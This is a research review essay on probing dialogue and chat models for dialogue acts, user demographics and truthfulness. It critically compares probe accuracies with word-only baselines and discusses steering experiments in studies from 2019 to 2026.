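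Noble and Maraev concluded that BERT's pre-trained states fundamentally lack information that matters for dialogue. Their score with BERT frozen can't establish this, because the classifier may have been poorly fitted. It predicted one of the two most common acts 86% of the time, although those acts make up 51% of the data. Santra and colleagues got 68.0% from frozen BERT on the same collection of calls. Their set-up differed in several ways, so the classifier can't explain all of the 12-point gap between the two results, but the gap is a reason not to treat either score as a property of BERT.

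Fine-tuning lowered DialoGPT's score on suitable responses by 6.5 points, perhaps because the model learned shortcuts that worked only when the wrong answers were random.

### A probe with its own decoder

Li and colleagues wanted a probe that would extract more information from a dialogue model than the two-layer network Saleh and colleagues had applied to averaged states. Their method, multi-source probing (MSP), uses the dialogue model's decoder for each probe task and freezes only the encoder.

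The decoder receives twelve artificial tokens, whose vectors it learns during probe training, in four groups of three. In each group, the first token attends only to the earlier utterances, the second only to the current one, and the third to everything. A step called late fusion then adds an ordinary average of the same part of the encoder's output:

Aₖ = Hₖ + MLP(average of Eₖ)

Here k is the history, the current utterance, or both together, Eₖ is the encoder's output for that part, Hₖ is the decoder's state, and MLP is a small neural network. The probe averages the three results and converts the average into a probability for each label.

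Li and colleagues used seven of the eight tasks from 2020, leaving out the pronoun task. They tested a small Transformer trained from scratch and the small versions of BlenderBot and DialoGPT, both pre-trained on Reddit. They trained all three on DailyDialog. The table gives the accuracy of probes that read the encoder state, averaged over the seven tasks from the individual scores. The last four rows add one component at a time.

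| Probe | Transformer | BlenderBot | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-layer probe | 76.4 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Artificial tokens, frozen decoder | 60.9 | 79.4 | 51.7 |
| Decoder retrained | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.6 |
| Separate attention to each part | 82.9 | 88.3 | 85.5 |
| Late fusion (full MSP) | 83.6 | 88.7 | 87.2 |

Retraining the decoder accounts for most of the rise from the second row to the last. Li and colleagues call separate attention a very central component and report that accuracy fell by more than 10% without it. The drop was that large only for the small Transformer, on one or two tasks. For BlenderBot, separate attention added 0.6 points on average.

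### More of the model or more of the task

A probe that retrains a whole decoder may be learning the tasks itself. Li and colleagues also ran both probes on random word vectors, which provides a check because these vectors identify the words but contain nothing the model has learned. The next table shows the average score with the ordinary probe, then with MSP.

| Model | Random word vectors | Trained word embeddings | Encoder state |
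|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69.6 → 75.2 | 77.6 → 82.5 | 76.4 → 83.6 |
| BlenderBot | 72.3 → 79.5 | 78.8 → 83.6 | 84.6 → 88.7 |
| DialoGPT | 74.8 → 79.4 | 80.0 → 85.6 | 83.1 → 87.2 |

In both pre-trained models, MSP improved the scores for random vectors more than those for encoder states. For BlenderBot, the gains were 7.2 points for random vectors and 4.1 for encoder states. Scores near 100% leave less room to improve, which may explain some of the difference, but most of the extra accuracy is not evidence about the encoder, because a retrained decoder can get it from the words.

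MSP's advantage does not come entirely from having more adjustable weights. When Li and colleagues enlarged the ordinary probe to about the size of MSP, its scores on the small Transformer rose by less than a point. The larger probe still received averages, while MSP could attend to individual words. Some of MSP's advantage therefore comes from correcting for pooling, but random vectors benefit from that correction too.

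The fairer comparison is between encoder states and word embeddings under the same probe. With MSP, the encoder state was ahead by 1.1 points in the Transformer, 5.0 in BlenderBot and 1.6 in DialoGPT. Li and colleagues present this as a finding that ordinary probes had missed. For the small Transformer that is right, but in the two pre-trained models the ordinary probe already put the encoder state ahead, by 5.7 and 3.1 points. The change since 2020 came mainly from the models. (Being ahead means only that the labels are easier to extract.)

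Pre-training also seems to have changed how much the states depend on word order. Li and colleagues shuffled the words within the history and within the current utterance. Shuffling can't change an average of word embeddings, so with the ordinary probe any real drop must come from the encoder. The average score fell by 0.2 points for the small Transformer, 5.1 for BlenderBot and 4.7 for DialoGPT. The small Transformer's result fits the 2019 experiments, in which shuffling words hardly affected small Transformers. The drops for BlenderBot and DialoGPT show that this was not a general property of Transformers, though part of each drop may come from the strangeness of scrambled text.

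Nonlinear probes don't always recover more information than linear ones. Dokme and Heck used both kinds on four of their chat models to decide which of two competing values currently applied. The nonlinear probes were right 49% to 56% of the time, and the linear ones 51% to 56%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Encoder-decoders and decoder-only models

Li and colleagues also concluded that decoder-only dialogue models like DialoGPT understand conversations less well than encoder-decoders like BlenderBot. In a decoder-only model, a word's state can't depend on later words, whereas BlenderBot's encoder reads in both directions. In "a cheap hotel", a decoder-only model's state at "cheap" can't record that the hotel should be cheap, although its state at "hotel" can.

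The scores offer limited support for this explanation. With MSP, BlenderBot scored higher than DialoGPT, by 1.5 points among the small models and 0.5 among the medium ones. With the ordinary probe, the medium DialoGPT scored 3.2 points higher than the medium BlenderBot. Among the small models, DialoGPT did better on the two tasks that consist of single utterances, and BlenderBot did better on the other five. That pattern fits the explanation, but the models differ in size and training data too. MSP was also at a disadvantage with DialoGPT, which has no attention from a decoder to a separate encoder, so Li and colleagues had to add those connections with random starting weights.

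In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training pairs of models on the same data with the same design. One model in each pair read in both directions and learned to fill in hidden words, and the other read forwards and learned to predict the next word. After fine-tuning, a two-directional model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while a forward-only model with 400 million scored 88.2. The forward-only models were better at generating text. These results confirm that forward-only models have a disadvantage in classification, but the tests did not use conversations, and the two-directional models had no decoder.

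The evidence is mixed on whether BERT or GPT-2 does better on dialogue tasks. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) reports linear-probe accuracies for dialogue acts of 59.0% for BERT and 56.6% for GPT-2, before any fine-tuning. Santra and colleagues (2021) found that frozen GPT-2 scored about a point higher than frozen BERT on dialogue acts in phone calls.

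## Reading a user's attributes from chat models, and how much the words already reveal

Since 2024, researchers have probed chat models (language models trained further to answer users) for traits of the user. The task resembles the persona task on PersonaChat, where every trained encoder scored zero, but the probe chooses among a few broad categories instead of thousands of keywords. In the first such tests, probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. A classifier that sees only the words of the same conversations does almost as well, so we can learn little about the model from these scores.

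### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no collection of real chats with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations with invented users. A typical instruction was to write a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. The resulting 13,900 conversations averaged 7.5 turns.

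As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues give no figure for education, because GPT-4 could not determine it unless the conversation stated it outright.

They trained two kinds of probe, both logistic regressions on a state of 5,120 numbers. For the reading probe, they appended the unfinished chatbot message "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and took the state at the message's last word. For the control probe, they took the state at the end of the user's last message, without adding anything. The added message prompts the model to combine information relevant to age, so the reading probe tests what the model can infer when prompted. The control probe tests something closer to the information the model has available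 just before it replies.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Conversations | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Reading probe, accuracy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probe, accuracy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Each probe's score comes from its best layer, which was chosen using the same conversations the probe was scored on, so the scores are slightly inflated.

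Asking the model directly worked much less well. When the user asked it to guess their gender, the model declined in 88% of the conversations. When it had to complete the unfinished sentence itself, it was right about gender 86% of the time. In one example, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. A probe can therefore detect information that the model's training keeps out of its replies.

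Chen and colleagues also argued that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. I don't think that follows. The probe reads the state at a single position, which in the first layers contains very little information from earlier in the conversation. Accuracy has to start low and rise as attention brings that information in, even if it is only a rough count of words that hint at the user's attributes.

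### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two other numbers. The floor is the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

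U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it only matches the floor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. The floor resembles the baseline in conditional probing, and the ceiling is the main addition.

A probe has little room to show that a model has inferred something about a user when simple word counts predict it about as well as a perfect reader could. This can happen with age if every user mentions their pension or their homework, because the words alone reveal it. It can also happen if users talk only about the weather, because even a perfect reader couldn't tell how old they are.

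The formula also applies to older dialogue results. The following two values are new calculations from accuracies that Saleh and colleagues published in 2020, and neither they nor Garg report them. The floor is the score from averaged GloVe vectors, and the ceiling is set to 100%. For the small Transformer's average over eight tasks,

U = (60.7 − 74.2) / (100 − 74.2) ≈ −0.52

and for the large Transformer on the topic of a conversation,

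U = (64.1 − 54.3) / (100 − 54.3) ≈ 0.21

The negative value means that the probe did worse with the encoder's averaged states than with averaged word vectors. This value is an average that includes the pronoun task, on which GloVe did worse than always giving the most common answer. Garg does not apply the formula to baselines that weak, and without this task the value is about −0.70.

The large Transformer recovered about a fifth of the headroom on topics. This estimate is rough because the topic scores have a standard error of about five points, which corresponds to about 0.1 in U. The true ceiling is probably also below 100%, since some conversations fit more than one topic. If the ceiling were 80%, U would be 0.38.

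The GloVe baseline also differs from Garg's baselines for language models, because GloVe's vectors contain outside information about which words are related. Garg's baselines use only the text and what a classifier can learn from the probe's training examples.

### The same conversations without the language model

For the role-played conversations, Garg trained a linear classifier without using a pre-trained model. Its inputs were counts of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, weighted so that very common ones matter less. The table gives its accuracy.

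| Text the classifier was trained and tested on | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| User's messages only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama-2-Chat's | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |
| Always choosing the most common category | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each reading probe's accuracy is within the 95% confidence interval of its floor, and each control probe's accuracy is below the floor. The reading probes' normalised scores (U) range from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender, but they mean very little because the headroom is so small. For age, the headroom is 0.02, so one point of accuracy changes U by 0.5. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores. The largest lead over the floor, two points on gender, is hard to distinguish from chance because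 the probe's score comes from 480 conversations and has a standard error of about one point.

The education result is the oddest, because GPT-4 could not determine a user's education from most conversations, yet the word classifier was right 97% of the time. The classifier had thousands of labelled examples, so it could learn which subjects and phrases the role-playing models used more often for each level of schooling, even if no single conversation made the level clear. A probe trained on the same labels could have learned the same patterns.

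The third row of the table supports this explanation. When the classifier was trained on one role-playing model's conversations and tested on the other's, it scored 6 to 16 points lower on the three attributes with data from both models. It had therefore partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text.

Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. A high floor is not evidence against one, because a chat model that did represent its user's age would have to infer it from the same words a human reader would. But these conversations make the task too easy to show whether the chat model has such a representation.

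A better test would use conversations in which the simple cues from training no longer work. Garg found such a case with probes that predict whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, the wording alone gave 97% to 99% accuracy. A word classifier trained on those statements fell to 49% on statements about Spanish translations, where the published probes still scored 97%. For user attributes, one could train a probe on GPT-3.5's conversations and test it on Llama-2-Chat's. If a gender probe still scored 0.94, it would close three quarters of the gap between a floor of 0.76 and a perfect score.

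Chen and colleagues ran one test of this general kind, giving their gender probes five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users without any retraining. The reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. I think this is the strongest reading result in the study, because people wrote the comments and the probe had never seen their style. It still needs a baseline from a word classifier trained on the role-played conversations and tested on the same comments. I suspect that classifier would score well below 0.85, but Garg's analysis covers only the role-played text.

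Their test with live users is less convincing than it looks. Nineteen people chatted with the system, and after six turns the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. But always answering "adult", "college or beyond" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, because only two of the nineteen were over 35, all had at least a college degree, and eleven were women.

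In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of the researchers, describe a later attempt to separate the user from the user's words. They gave the socioeconomic probe the sentence "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and compared the result with that for a sentence in which George reports that his friend has a Rolls-Royce. They repeated this for car brands from Kia upwards, and presented the results as support for the view that the chat model represents the user rather than making simple word associations. The design is good because it changes the owner while keeping the brand name the same. But the sentences also differ in other words, so a classifier that counts word pairs such as "I have" could separate some of them.

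### What the interventions still show

The floor has no bearing on the other half of the 2024 study, in which Chen and colleagues changed the states and looked at the replies. They took the direction that a probe had learned and added it to the state at the last position of the input:

h′ = h + N v

Here v is the direction and N is the strength of the push, which they set to 8 for the control probes. They applied the push in ten layers and repeated it until the reply was complete. They did not change the conversation's text.

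For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with pushes in opposite directions, for example towards an older adult and towards an adolescent. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its push, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Direction from | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
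|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probe | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Reading probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Guessing would produce even the lowest rate, 24 of 30, less than once in a thousand tries. Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. When asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii, the model first mentioned direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

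So the probes found directions that can change what the model writes. A word classifier could match their accuracy but couldn't have found these directions. The control probes also steered the model better on all four attributes despite being slightly less accurate, which is another reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how important its direction is to the model's output.

It is less clear what the directions represent. A push towards high status may change the model's estimate of the user, or it may make expensive things more likely in any text. One could test this by applying the same push while the model writes a story about a stranger's holiday. If the stranger's hotel also became more expensive, the direction would represent wealth in general.

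Adding a signal, unlike removing one, may show that the model can respond to something it rarely produces on its own. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, worked with signals that the conversation itself had put into the model's state. They had GPT-4o write sets of five-turn dialogues on the same topics. In some versions, the user's messages contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. In others, the cues were neutral. Every dialogue ended with the same request for five films.

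Yan and colleagues subtracted the state after the neutral dialogue from the state after the cued one. In five models, this difference tended to be larger when the film recommendations shifted more, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was much weaker where the recommendations hardly shifted. That alone is modest evidence, since a stronger cue could increase both the difference and the shift. But when they removed the direction during generation, the shift often shrank, in many cases more than when they told the model to disregard demographics. Performance on general benchmarks mostly held up. Removing one attribute's influence without affecting another's worked only for some models and attributes.

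This is better evidence of use than steering alone, but it doesn't show what the model was using. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get different film recommendations because the model has inferred the user's race, or because Kwanzaa has become a topic of the conversation.

### Conversations with real participants

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations between chat models and people who had reported their own attributes. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, contributed 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 participants in India and the United States. The participants came from data-labelling platforms, and their conversations were not everyday chats. Three quarters of the conversations in the second dataset began with one of 560 prepared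 prompts. In much of PRISM, the organisers asked participants to discuss their values or something controversial, but nobody in either dataset was told to display their age or gender.

The researchers trained linear probes on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and kept all of each participant's conversations on the same side of the train-test split. They scored the probes with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of each group so that small groups count as much as large ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the highest scores were around 40 with all groups included and around 70 when the probe chose between two groups of equal size. The probes did best on English proficiency. Most probes beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their scores were far below the accuracies on role-played users.

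Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer who a user is from a single conversation. However, the conversations may contain little information about the user for probes to detect. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer users' attributes from the PRISM conversations, it beat the strategy of always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. It scored 58.6 on gender, compared with 49.8 for that strategy, but only 33.0 on education, where the strategy scored 59.7.

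If a strong model with the full text can't do much better than this, the highest achievable score is probably low. Kimi gives an imperfect estimate of that limit, because it wasn't trained on these labels and named the common groups too often. A text classifier trained on the same participants would give a lower bound and a better estimate of how much the conversations reveal. Without one, the low probe scores could mean either that the models missed information about the users or that the users revealed little.

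The researchers added questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and looked for what predicted the models' advice. Their main result was that the topic of the conversation generally predicted it best. For instance, earlier talk of luxury travel went with higher salary recommendations, and talk of job hunting with lower ones.

The next table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

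| | Same demographic group | Different demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, while changing the group adds at most $14. But younger participants talked more about job hunting, so they received slightly lower recommendations on average. When the researchers added topics to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic features fell by about 14%, which suggests that topic explains only part of the group differences.

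The same overlap can make a probe's score misleading. Dialogue encoders often represent the current topic, so a probe for age could score above chance just by detecting that a conversation is about job hunting. Shuffling the age labels among conversations on the same topic would show how much of the score comes from topic.

### A name that a probe can read

A user's name is a more direct cue to gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) began with 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used more features that earlier studies associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other used fewer. They then added an instruction to sign off with one of twenty common names, ten typical of women and ten of men.

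Their probes used the states of Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the words of the request. At the best layer, a probe identified the writing style with 0.988 accuracy and the gender of the name with 0.717, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The style of the request affected how complex and formal the reply was, but the name had virtually no effect on any of the measures.

This looks like a clear case of information that is present but unused, and Van Koevering and Field interpret it that way, but the two findings may come from different models. They ran the probes on Llama, while the name experiment seems to have used GPT-4, which a note in the paper gives as the source of all results unless otherwise stated. Repeating the name experiment on Llama would show whether the model that contains the information also fails to use it.

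The score of 0.717 should also be compared with what the words alone reveal. Someone with a list of the twenty names could classify every request correctly, so this baseline is 1 and no probe could beat it. The probe probably scored lower because it used an average over the whole request, and the name is only a word or two of that. If the same names occurred in the training and test data, the probe could also have memorised individual names without finding anything they share. Testing it on new names would help show whether it had.

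Here too, "no effect" means only no effect on the measured properties, such as length, readability, politeness and formality. The replies presumably ended with the requested name, so the model did use it. A name's gender could still affect something that wasn't measured, such as which achievements a job application mentions.

### Facts and preferences that users state themselves

The PersonaChat questions were about facts like having four children, which are much more varied than age or gender. The closest recent successors cover more attributes than the 2024 study, but they define the right answer differently.

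In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed for what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is true. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its preferred answers as labels. The thirteen attributes include gender, continent, income, emotional state and trust in AI. They used about 27,000 real chats and added 31,000 adversarial prompts to get a wider range of beliefs.

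They compared these probes with others trained on prompts that put a greeting and an explicit cue about the user before an unrelated task. The table gives the range of macro F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | Tested on supplied cues | Tested on the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| The model's beliefs | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

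A probe that is almost perfect on users who announce an attribute is therefore a poor guide to what the model infers when they don't. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the two situations produce different representations. The first probe may also have learned little more than the wording of the cues, which came from a fixed set, so a classifier using only the words would also score very high. The labels differ too, since the first test uses what the cue indicated and the second uses what the model guessed.

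They then changed the model's beliefs about the user with a method that compresses the model's state to 128 numbers and learns how to write those numbers back. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push in this smaller space changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. A push of equal size on the original state changed 21%, and a random one 13%. Answers about the other twelve attributes also changed 37% of the time, so the edits were far from selective. These rates are for multiple-choice answers about the user, but the edits could also change ordinary replies, such as which film the model recommended.

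The SynthSys dataset comes closer to the variety of a persona, with 80 attributes such as employment and marital status. According to *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), the dataset's creators kept only dialogues in which the model's answers to several questions agreed with the attribute. The study uses a second language model to read the first one's states and answer questions about the user. It trains this reader on 78 attributes and tests it on gender and age, which were left out of this training. Holding out whole attributes is a stricter test than holding out conversations. But a language model can infer far more on its own than a logistic regression can, so a baseline in which the same reader sees only the text would be especially useful.

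For preferences that users state outright, the evidence comes from behaviour instead of probes. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether a model's recommendations follow a preference the user stated earlier. When 300 turns separated the preference from the question, Claude 3 Sonnet followed it on 7.7% of hotel questions. Adding a reminder to the question raised this to 86.5%. Most of the preferences must therefore have been recoverable from the conversation, but the model failed to apply them without the reminder. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

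None of these studies repeats the PersonaChat task on a chat model. The dataset would suit this quite well because its collection software rejected messages that copied the persona. A classifier that sees only the words should therefore score lower than it would on conversations written to display an attribute. Some persona facts never come up in the conversations, so the highest achievable accuracy would need checking first.

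## Following what a chat model encodes from turn to turn

Most of the probes for user attributes give one score per conversation, so they don't show whether a chat model still has access to something the user said several turns earlier. Studies from 2025 and 2026 applied probes at successive points in the same conversation. Early information was usually recoverable later, but a probe trained at one point often failed at another. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

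### Six rounds after an introduction

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built conversations from templates, so they knew exactly what each user had revealed. The user first introduces themselves, either stating one attribute, such as being 16 years old, or giving no personal information. In the six rounds that follow, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and the model replies. Some topics are neutral, such as bread, while others are stereotypically linked to a group, as miso soup is to Asian people.

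| Introduction | Later topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | neutral | 250 |
| No personal information | stereotyped | 3,000 |
| Attribute stated | neutral | 3,250 |
| Attribute stated | stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

The 14,000 conversations cover 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all with open weights.

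Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes on the introductions alone. Like Chen and colleagues in 2024, they appended an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and read the model's hidden state at that point. Each probe also had a "no information" class. In cross-validation, accuracy reached 100% by the middle layers, as expected, since the answer appears in the introductions in a few fixed phrases. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, right after the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds.

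They also measured surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to each group's name as the next words of the unfinished sentence. The table shows how often, in percent, the result of each measure matched the stated group after six neutral rounds. The probe is listed first and lowest surprisal second.

| Attribute | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 86.6 / 89.1 | 99.4 / 91.8 | 66.6 / 87.2 |
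| Gender | 94.4 / 69.3 | 94.3 / 77.2 | 44.1 / 90.4 |
| Race | 99.8 / 91.6 | 91.0 / 98.8 | 74.5 / 72.1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 99.8 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 92.2 / 100.0 |

In Llama, probe accuracy stayed above 90% for all four attributes. In OLMo, it fell from 100% to 67% for age and to 44% for gender. Judging by the probes alone, much of the introduction would seem to have disappeared from OLMo's states.

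### A lower score without lost information

The surprisal results contradict that reading. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because surprisal always favours some group, while the probe can output "no information". A model may also default to a group that happens to be right. The detailed results can be used to check this for OLMo.

Six neutral rounds after users introduced themselves as women, OLMo's probe identified them as women in only 8.9% of conversations. Yet "female" had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of those same conversations, compared with 16.4% when users hadn't stated a gender. The introduction was therefore still affecting OLMo's predictions, even though the probe usually failed to detect it.

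This disagreement between the two measures matters because of the model's architecture. A language model computes its next-word probabilities from the final layer's state, using much the same formula as multiclass logistic regression. Its output layer is in effect a linear probe that training has fitted to every position in a text. If the output layer can separate the groups, the final state must contain the information in an accessible form.

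An invented example shows how a probe can fail in this way. Suppose one number in the state is +1 for women and −1 for men after the introduction, and the probe predicts "woman" whenever that number is positive. The table gives four possibilities six rounds later, assuming equal numbers of women and men.

| What has happened to the number | Women | Men | Original probe | Newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
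| Nothing | +1 | −1 | 100% | 100% |
| It has shifted for everyone | −2 | −4 | 50% | 100% |
| It has reversed | −1 | +1 | 0% | 100% |
| The difference has gone | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The original probe scores 50% on the later round whether its outputs have all shifted to one side of the decision boundary or the two classes no longer differ. A new probe trained on states from that round would tell these cases apart. So would a ranking measure such as the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

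OLMo's errors look more like a shift toward a younger age group than a loss of information about age. The age probe labelled 65.4% of the self-described teenagers as children and only 31.8% correctly, although "teenager" had the lowest surprisal in 78.8% of these conversations. Some of the higher scores in other models are also suspect. After six neutral rounds with users who had never mentioned their age, the probe should have answered "no information", but it labelled all of them as children in Gemma and 90.4% of them in Llama.

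Surprisal also has problems as a measure. In Gemma's neutral conversations without a stated attribute, the reported shares for the four age groups add up to about 275%, so several groups must often have tied for the lowest value. The evidence for misfit is strongest for OLMo, where such ties were rare.

### When topics outweigh a stated identity

Stereotyped topics changed both measures even when users had said nothing about themselves. After six rounds of topics associated with Asian people, Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

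Stating an identity reduced the effect but didn't always prevent it. The next table shows some cases where the stated identity conflicted with the one associated with the topics. Each cell gives the percentage of times the measure picked the stated group, then the percentage for the group associated with the topics.

| Model | Stated identity | Topics associated with | Probe | Lowest surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
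| Gemma | man | women | 55.8 / 41.4 | 51.2 / 50.4 |
| Gemma | Black | Asian people | 34.1 / 65.9 | 38.0 / 63.6 |
| Gemma | white | Asian people | 32.0 / 68.0 | 41.6 / 62.4 |
| Llama | man | women | 60.6 / 28.6 | 31.2 / 69.2 |
| Llama | woman | men | 55.0 / 38.6 | 71.2 / 29.6 |
| OLMo | man | women | 42.2 / 0.0 | 85.6 / 14.4 |
| OLMo | woman | men | 1.9 / 6.4 | 74.0 / 26.0 |

The results for race in Gemma are the most convincing because the two measures agree. In Llama, they disagree about men who discussed topics associated with women. Llama's default was "female", which had the lowest surprisal in every neutral conversation where the user gave no gender. The men's introductions partly overcame this default, but the topics they discussed restored it.

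These conversations can't fully separate what the model encodes about the user from the effect of the topic. After six requests about Asian food and hobbies, the word "Asian" may become more likely in any sentence about a person. One could test this by ending the unfinished sentence with "this user's neighbour is" instead. If the prediction for the neighbour changed just as much, the topics would be making the word more likely regardless of who was being described, and we could conclude little about how the model represents the user.

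### What the models answered, and a correction by steering

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked the models directly, with questions such as "What is my race?". After six neutral rounds, Llama named the stated race in 89.3% of its answers, Gemma in 41.4% and OLMo in 0.7%. Most failures were refusals or answers that named no group. OLMo still assigned the stated race the lowest surprisal in 72.1% of conversations, so its answers are a poor measure of what its states contain.

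Direct answers rarely named the stereotyped group. Answers to indirect requests, such as one for a story about the user at a festival from their culture, named it more often. When users had discussed topics associated with Hispanic people without stating their race, 34.3% of Llama's answers to indirect requests mentioned a Hispanic identity, compared with none after neutral topics. When users had told Gemma their gender but discussed topics stereotypically associated with another, 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped gender. The researchers counted keywords, which missed subtler effects, such as Llama sometimes replying in Spanish to users who had said they were Hispanic.

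To correct the clashes, the researchers added the probe's direction for the stated group to the model's states in ten layers. This worked well on their measures. For women who discussed topics associated with men, the share of OLMo's indirect answers that mentioned the right gender rose from 26.2% to 91.7%. In most cases across the three models, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in nearly every conversation. The paper's text gives a minimum of 77%, but the lowest figure in its tables is 52.8%, for non-binary users in Llama.

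OLMo's probe identified only 1.9% of these women, yet its direction steered the answers effectively. A probe's direction can apparently influence the output even at a point in the conversation where its boundary is in the wrong place.

Part of the improvement may come from making certain words more likely. In one Gemma example with a male user, the story broke down into repetitions of the word "son" as the researchers steered more strongly. The method also requires knowing the user's stated identity beforehand. When users hadn't stated one, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and mentions of the stereotyped group often increased. The training examples for that class were plain greetings, so its direction may represent the start of a conversation more than the absence of a belief about the user.

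### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases like the reversed row in the invented example. They studied whether answers are true, not user attributes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and took the state at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression learned to tell true answers from false ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They summarised its performance as a margin:

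margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the true and false answers to question qᵢ. A margin near zero means the probe no longer separates the answers. A clearly negative margin means it scores the false answers higher than the true ones, which couldn't happen if the information had disappeared.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of false answers followed. The margin on new general questions became negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed both results too. The probe might have learned which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on ordinary and opposite-day examples together to find a direction that followed the truth in both.

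They then replayed two longer conversations to the model. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The retrained probe's margin stayed roughly stable for general questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern.

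| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0.0 |

The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with sets of only about 20 questions, and the study covers few conversations. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because the right answers about consciousness are debatable.

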